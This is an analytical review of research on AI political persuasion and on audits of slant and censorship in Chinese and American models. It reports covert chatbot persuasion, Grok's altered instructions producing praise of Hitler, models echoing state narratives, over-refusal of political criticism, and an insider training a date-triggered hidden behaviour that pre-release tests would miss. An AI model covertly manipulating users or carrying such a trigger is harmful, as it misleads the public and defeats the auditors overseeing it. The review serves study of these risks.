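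### Newer models against advertisements and debaters

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer closed models on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. A campaign video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. In a similar comparison on the minimum wage, the video appeared as a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier experiment instead.

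The video lasted up to a minute, and the typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time. A campaign would still benefit from that advantage if voters were willing to spend the time, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute than an advertisement.

In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 (11.8 points). This ranking depends heavily on the instructions. With plain instructions, GPT-5 was ahead, at 20.4 points to Claude's 17.4. Telling the models to use facts cut GPT-5's effect to 11.0 points but raised Claude's to 20.3. So the benefit of facts and evidence in the earlier experiments doesn't carry over to every model. A campaign that has tested its instructions on a slightly weaker model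 may be more persuasive than one that bought the best model without testing.

Frontier models were also more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the issues and prepare in advance, but the models still moved people by 4.6 points more. The models also moved people by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, they raised over three times as much money for charity as canvassers.

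The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its replies to match, it was exactly as persuasive as coached debaters. Cheap models also write much faster than people, so this advantage may already be widely available. But the researchers tested only frontier models, and a small model might write just as much but make weaker arguments.

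### Whether frontier models have regained a lead

The small Llama matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but by the time *Science* published the result, OpenAI had released a more persuasive version. In the last of the three experiments, the March 2025 version moved people by 11.8 points, about three more than the older one. A single round of post-training by OpenAI had thus increased persuasiveness roughly as much as everything the researchers had done to the small model.

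In the more recent contest with the debaters, frontier models moved people by about 14 points, five more than the small Llama did. But the debaters had picked issues they thought would be easy to argue, and all the models had the instructions that had worked best before, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from better models.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compare open and closed models more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In single conversations about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82. The open-weight model was about two-thirds as persuasive, though the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek V3.2 is a large model, so this is evidence about the lag between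 open and closed models, not about small models.

Large open-weight models tend to do well in simulations that replace the human listener with a program. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest persuaders, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports strong manipulative abilities in both GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. But experiments with people are much better evidence. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) shows that the ranking of persuaders changes with the simulated listener, and that some simulated listeners give in to trivial arguments.

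Frontier models are probably moderately more persuasive than open-weight models used without further training. No published experiment has compared frontier models with a small 2026 model trained specifically to persuade, so it is unknown which is more persuasive. That comparison would matter most for a campaign or propagandist with little money.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot talk to one that has not been instructed to change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied the influence of such chatbots. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

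The six models influenced people to a similar degree, and no difference between them remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This fits the idea that influence doesn't depend on having the best model, but it is weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive, because the researchers tested for differences within each of 12 topics, with only about 43 people per model and topic.

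The study also offers a standard for judging whether influence is acceptable. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Hewitt and colleagues compared the chatbots' effects on opinion about 65 proposals with the results of four such polls. The chatbots tended to shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation had, but they didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, as deliberation had. The researchers suspect sycophancy is the reason, though they didn't test for it.

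A chatbot that passes this test could still be a bad influence, since it might mislead people into the same conclusions. The test is most useful as a warning. If any developer's model began pushing users in a direction that informed groups of citizens hadn't taken, someone should investigate why.

### How quickly the effects fade

| What people discussed | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
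|---|---|---|
| Social media's benefits | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| UK political issues, with several frontier models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Giving to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The third row comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to almost zero. A campaign that reached voters in spring would therefore have lost most of the benefit by autumn. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't form a single curve, but the effect faded substantially in all of them.

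One experiment had a more worrying result. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements, compared with that of a neutral conversation, was about as large after two weeks as on the first day. The experiment had only about fifty participants, too few to establish whether changes in moral views last longer than changes in political ones.

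Repeated conversations might make up for the fading of a persuasive effect, because people talk to chatbots far more often than they see a canvasser. But a persuader would need people to keep coming back to the same subject, which they rarely do.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Paid participants in these experiments have to talk about the subject they are given. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when participants can choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features people expect, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on basic income, without telling them, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week.

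The hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the experiment, some participants who had used an ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

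The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities, and 40% of the targeted users never encountered the subject. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the result. Among people who received the message because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing mention of about fifty words is much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

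Even this restrained campaign led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The result is reassuring about hidden instructions, but less reassuring about other methods of persuasion. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, didn't train it to persuade, and chose one narrow issue. A company could slant many subjects at once, which might have a larger total effect but would give outsiders more chances to notice. Most participants used the chatbot for about three months in total, whereas many people have used the same chatbot for years.

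### An audience is harder to get than a persuader

Suppose a campaign has a very persuasive chatbot and gets 1% of voters to talk to it. If support among those voters rises by 21 points, support among all voters rises by 0.21 points. A company whose chatbot half of all voters use would need to move each user by only 0.42 points to have the same effect. In this example, the share of voters reached matters much more than whether the model is DeepSeek or Claude.

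Persuasive models have spread more widely than persuasive power. A small group can now use a model that persuades as well as many professional canvassers do, but can't reach an audience like ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

Users still decide what to talk about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Nearly 6% of conversations were about politics and social issues in general. People who bring up politics are probably more interested in it than most, and their opinions may be harder to change.

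Campaigns can also contact voters first, and some reportedly use AI to hold text-message conversations with them. An open-weight model would be good enough for this. These campaigns have to get past spam filters and people's dislike of texts from strangers. They may also have to disclose that they are using AI to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling it only as an AI made no difference.

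*Just the Facts* found a smaller drop, of 1.8 points, when people knew that a chatbot would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. The margin of error is wide enough that disclosure could have had no effect or a fairly large one. People may also react differently to a warning when the chatbot is arguing about policy. Requiring disclosure of persuasive intent looks more promising than requiring an AI label, but it would work best against law-abiding campaigns, which are the least worrying.

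### Minds changed and contests won

Whether followers can catch up in persuasion depends on how one measures success. If the measure is the share of people who change their minds, the convergence theorems imply that followers will eventually catch up, because that share can't exceed 100%. Frontier models still have room to improve on this measure. In the contest with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to a frontier model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

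The real ceiling on persuasion is probably well below 100%, because people have limited time to read. In the same study, a slowed-down model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while an unrestricted one made about 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another four points would take about 110 claims. At the same length per claim, a person would have to read nearly 6,000 words, and few would. If volume is what makes models persuasive, they may already be close to the limit of what a typical reader will read, and cheaper models can catch up with them at that limit.

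When two campaigns compete, a small lead in persuasive ability can matter a lot, even if both models are near the limit of how persuasive a model can be. Suppose one campaign's model moves people by 14 points and its rival's by 12. If both talk to every voter and their effects offset each other, the stronger one gains a net two points, enough to win a close election. As both models get closer to the limit, though, the gap between them shrinks, and the result depends more on which campaign reaches more people or has the better case.

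That assumes voters add up what they hear from each side. If they instead compare the two and side with whichever argues better, a tiny difference in skill could decide nearly every contest, as it can between two strong chess engines. Accuracy might also matter more, since an opponent could point out false claims that a listener alone would miss. We don't know which description is closer to the truth, because these experiments measured how well a model persuades a listener, and none had two AI persuaders compete for the same person.

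Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest rent the same model, its developer can tilt the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A campaign can avoid this control by running an open-weight model on its own servers, though that model may be slightly less persuasive than the rented one.

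## Audits of who shapes what models say

A developer can influence what people read without instructing its model to persuade anyone, because it largely determines which questions the model answers and what the answers leave out. Researchers audit models for slants by asking many of them the same questions and comparing the replies. Audits have found strong political restrictions in Chinese open-weight models, especially when users write in Chinese. They have also found slants in American models, but those slants are usually weaker and harder to explain.

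### How an audit works

An auditor needs comparison questions as well as sensitive ones. If a model won't discuss a protest in China, it may be censoring Chinese politics or avoiding all politics, and a question about a protest in France helps tell these apart. The auditor then translates the questions, asks each one many times because a model's answers vary, and has people or another model classify the replies.

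*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is a peer-reviewed audit of nine models. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to the models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They recorded refusals, answer length and whether answers were completely wrong. Thirty of the questions covered less sensitive subjects, which people can look up on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine.

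Open refusals alone are a poor measure of censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek-R1 but that other companies' models would answer. R1 openly refused fewer than 3% of them. To the rest it gave a stock reply favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of political replies in Chinese neither answered nor openly refused, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate the limits in Chinese.

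An audit measures a model's defaults on one day, through one access route and usually at the start of a conversation. It can't show what users come to believe, since they may never ask the question or may distrust the answer. Pan and Xu suggest that people who already know about a forbidden subject often ask about it to test the model, and learn little from a refusal. A student who has never heard of a dissident is more likely to be misled. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that gave some people censored answers and others complete ones.

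### Chinese models on sensitive subjects

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often than the others.

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023–2025) | 0–3% |

DeepSeek's answers were also completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

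Chinese text on the internet has been censored for years, so a model could pick up these gaps from its training data without its developer doing anything. Pan and Xu think this is only part of the explanation. Switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, and the difference between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive questions. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the audit that predates them, refused least. But it is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

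CAISI, a US government body, reached a similar conclusion in September 2025, reporting that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute gap is smaller than that ratio may suggest. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 followed these narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

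CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the questions changed, these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

CAISI's test checks only for one party's talking points, so it would miss a slant towards the American government. CAISI is also part of a department whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the academic audits found similar results, so politics is unlikely to have produced the finding. The finding's age is a bigger problem, because CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no political test.

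Newer evidence suggests that writing in English doesn't always avoid the slant. Messing (2026) used a language model to compare nine current models' answers in pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

The limits also affect questions about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that, when asked about subjects such as human rights or ethnic minorities elsewhere, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (2026) describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek's output on the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, was vague but included an unprompted statement that China had consistently supported peace.

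### Limits in the weights and filters around them

A Chinese developer can restrict answers by training the model to avoid a subject or by running a separate filter on its own service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained restriction but not the filter. Auditors can tell the two apart by asking the same question through the developer's service and on a downloaded copy running on a machine they control.

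Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's limits on what it will say persist when people run the model privately, so those limits are in its weights. Kimi K2.6 is a clear example of a filter outside the weights. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked models questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi refused 20 of them as "high risk" on Moonshot's own service, but answered all 20 when Spörer sent them through an intermediary company.

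None of the refused questions was political. Eight concerned the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Another six concerned Nintendo, and there was no apparent reason for those refusals. Refusals were very rare overall, but a bank that used the service to process thousands of reports would find some answers missing where it didn't expect it.

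*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests involving 50 accurate statements critical of China. Ten models handled these requests much like those on other political subjects. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of them but only 70% of harmless political requests, so its caution was not specific to China. The benchmark separates blocking by a provider from refusal by a model, and some of the results for Chinese models came from provider blocking.

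CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the developer's service might give different results. Testing downloaded weights may therefore understate the limits that users of a Chinese chatbot face. If auditors test the chatbot instead, they may overstate the limits a foreign company inherits when it downloads the model. Consumer apps can also restrict users more than either test would show. Pan and Xu found that some questions made Ernie Bot end the conversation and erase it from the user's history.

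*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes models that interpret images shifting from refusing to answer towards answering in the state's terms. Users can see a refusal or an error message, but they may not notice a slanted answer. If text models change in the same way, refusal rates could fall while the slant stays the same or gets worse.

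### Attempts to retrain Chinese models

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. In *R1 1776*, the company says the new model, which has the same name, is uncensored and that the company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Outsiders largely confirmed that the model is uncensored. Naseh and colleagues gave it all 10,030 of their prompts and found no refusals or stock replies.

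The retrained model, R1 1776, gave less reliable answers, however. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer, and when GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers, it judged R1 1776's more accurate only 42% of the time. For instance, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, but the result suggests that a developer can remove a model's reluctance to discuss a subject without giving the model accurate knowledge of it.

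Distillation can also produce a model without the original's limits. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, which refused or gave stock replies to at most 0.3% of the same prompts. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a similar result from the start-up CTGT, which trained a financial model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in such facilities. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, on 152 pairs of questions.

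These student models probably learned few political limits because their training data contained few political questions. When Naseh and colleagues added just 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and did about as well as before on maths and science. A developer may therefore inherit almost none of a Chinese model's political limits by distilling it for coding, but many of them by distilling its conversations about world affairs.

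*Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), is more pessimistic. It found that developers building on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance in them. The two findings are compatible if refusals are easier to remove than a slanted choice of facts. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock replies, so they could have missed an answer that discussed Taiwan at length but left out what its voters want.

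### Slants in American models

Governments can affect models they don't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

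They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. When asked political questions in Chinese, the new version gave an answer more favourable to China than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the result.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat this experiment on their own models, so Waight and colleagues compared those models' answers in two languages. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o's Chinese answer was the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's 88%. Messing, a co-author of the study, later found the same pattern in every current model he tested.

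Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China, which would produce a similar gap without state involvement. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* addresses part of this problem by comparing answers in simplified characters, standard on the mainland, with answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. It found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested.

American models also seem to apply other countries' speech laws to people who live elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models for material criticising political leaders. The Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about five that don't. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

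Osmonbekov gives some of the results for protest flyers, with five requests for each leader:

| Leader | Refusals by Claude Sonnet 4 | Refusals by Gemini 3 Pro | Refusals by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Thailand's king | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia's crown prince | 5 | 4 | |
| Donald Trump | 0 | | 0 |
| Charles III | 0 | | 0 |

Llama's weights are open and the other two models are closed, so openness doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini's reasoning often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* notes that the Oversight Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. The models may have learned from their training text that such criticism is dangerous, or developers may have made them cautious about anything illegal. In either case, the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that applications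 built on these models could pass the restrictions on to their own users.

### Grok's instructions

A company can change what a chatbot says much faster by editing the instructions it receives before every conversation than by training it. Three examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. The company started publishing Grok's instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

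xAI itself made the July change. Its new instructions encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims and not to worry about causing offence, and Grok was soon praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instructions and apologised, saying that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. Stricter reviews are meant to stop a rogue employee from changing the instructions, but they do little when the company's leadership wants the change.

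All three changes were clumsy enough for users to notice. Someone inside a company who wanted to sway an election could be more careful. Outsiders do most of their testing around a model's release, but staff can change its instructions at any time afterwards. An insider could limit the slant to one subject, one region or the last month of a campaign. An insider with access to training could also teach the model to change its behaviour only when a certain date appears in its instructions, and tests run before that date would probably miss the change.

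Suppose an altered instruction slants one conversation in a thousand. An auditor who holds 500 ordinary conversations has a 39% chance of seeing the effect, and a single odd answer proves little. If the service has a billion users who each have ten conversations a week, the same instruction would slant ten million conversations a week.

An insider who secretly slants a chatbot's answers risks being caught, because colleagues can read the logs and users often get chatbots to reveal their instructions. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion suggested that a slant strong enough to change many votes would also be easier to notice. Hidden slants are still a serious possibility, but an insider who can alter a chatbot's answers may not be able to decide an election.

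### Which sources a chatbot cites

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so the choice of sources affects what users read even if the model doesn't change. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes two sudden drops in how often ChatGPT cites the discussion site Reddit. In September 2025, Reddit's share of citations fell from about 10% to 2%. In August 2026, it fell from an average of 3.8% to 0.5% in little more than a week.

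OpenAI didn't explain either drop. Analysts linked the first to a technical change in Google's search results, though that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. They linked the second to a change in how ChatGPT divides a question into searches. Both changes could have been made without a political motive, and outsiders noticed them mainly because marketing companies track citations for their clients. A person asking about chemotherapy may have received more information from hospitals and less from patients without knowing that anything had changed.

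Chatbots can also keep using a source as it goes out of date. Updates to articles on Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, apparently stopped in April 2026, and by August more than 13,000 suggested corrections were pending. One analysis estimated that AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times.

An audit of downloaded weights would not detect influence from the search system, because that system is separate from the model. A company that runs an open-weight model can choose its own search tool, but it may then depend on whoever runs that tool.

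### An altered instruction and a modified open model

An employee at a company whose closed chatbot has a billion users could try to make it play down a corruption scandal by adding a sentence to its instructions. Someone else with the same aim could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a few dozen slanted answers and post it on Hugging Face as an improved version.

| | Altered instruction | Modified open model |
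|---|---|---|
| Who is reached | Potentially every user, within minutes | People who download it, and customers of any app that adopts it |
| Who can detect it | Staff who can see the change; outsiders must infer it from answers | Anyone who tests the file |
| Who can undo it | The company, for everyone | Each operator, for its own copy |
| Who is answerable | A known company | The uploader, who may be anonymous, and the operators of apps |

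The main advantage of someone who alters a closed company's model is an existing audience, whereas someone who releases a modified open-weight model has to persuade people to choose it over many better-known ones. If a popular app adopts the modified model, though, the app's operator has the same central control as the closed company.

Hidden changes are harder to detect in a closed service, partly because outsiders can't test the old version once the company removes the instruction it added. A saved copy of a modified open-weight model doesn't change, so two auditors can run identical tests on it years apart and compare it with the original. But auditors may never examine an obscure model, and a hidden trigger could escape testing in either case.

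A company that runs a closed model can fix its chatbot quickly, as xAI did in July 2025, but it can't correct what people have already read. Nobody can recall a modified open-weight model, but users who learn of the problem can return to the original weights, which customers of a closed service can't do.

Knowing which company to blame helps only if someone can show what it did and the law or angry customers give it a reason to care. The US Federal Trade Commission has raised the possibility that AI companies slant answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, which AEI considers speculative. The chain of responsibility is longer for open models. MPF warns that under the current EU AI Act, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a local company's chatbot without knowing which model it runs on.

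While it lasts, an altered instruction is more dangerous than a modified model because it reaches more people. A modified model usually does less harm but can keep doing it for years. Open weights reduce the danger from altered instructions only if enough people use models outside the largest services.

### Whether more developers mean more viewpoints

Audits offer some evidence that more developers give users more choice. In the Oversight Board's tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political criticism, while other models refused many. Someone who couldn't get a flyer about Thailand's king from Claude could have got one from another model. Spörer found that the Chinese models GLM-5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 read an Indian company's revenue correctly when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not.

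Models from different companies often share influences. They are trained on much of the same web text, which helps explain why all the current models in Messing's tests were more favourable to China in Chinese. Many are also trained on one another's outputs, and sycophancy is common to the whole industry.

Some products also share an ancestor. Albergotti reports that the American company Cursor used a Kimi model as the base for its Composer 2 coding model. Suppose ten equally popular apps run on open-weight models, but six of them use the same base. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares and divides one by the total:

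1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5

By this measure, the ten apps offer about as much variety as two and a half independent models. This understates the variety if the apps retrain their models heavily, because retraining can change a model's answers, as the differences between R1 and R1 1776 show. Measuring the answers themselves is therefore better.

Raw agreement can mislead here. Suppose each of two models gives a government's official line on 20% of questions. Even if they do so independently, their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually match 90% of the time, their similarity beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, is:

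(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Spörer found low agreement among 20 models on financial questions and suggested combining several to get more reliable answers. But models can still make the same mistake. Six of the 20 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, invented growth figures for an Indian company. Financial questions also have correct answers, so disagreement often means that one model is wrong, not that users are getting a wider range of views.

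For political questions, the similarity that matters between models is what they all omit. If three chatbots leave out a protest because the same censored text shaped their training, asking a second or third will only make a user more confident that nothing happened. Disagreement among them would show the user that there is something to investigate.
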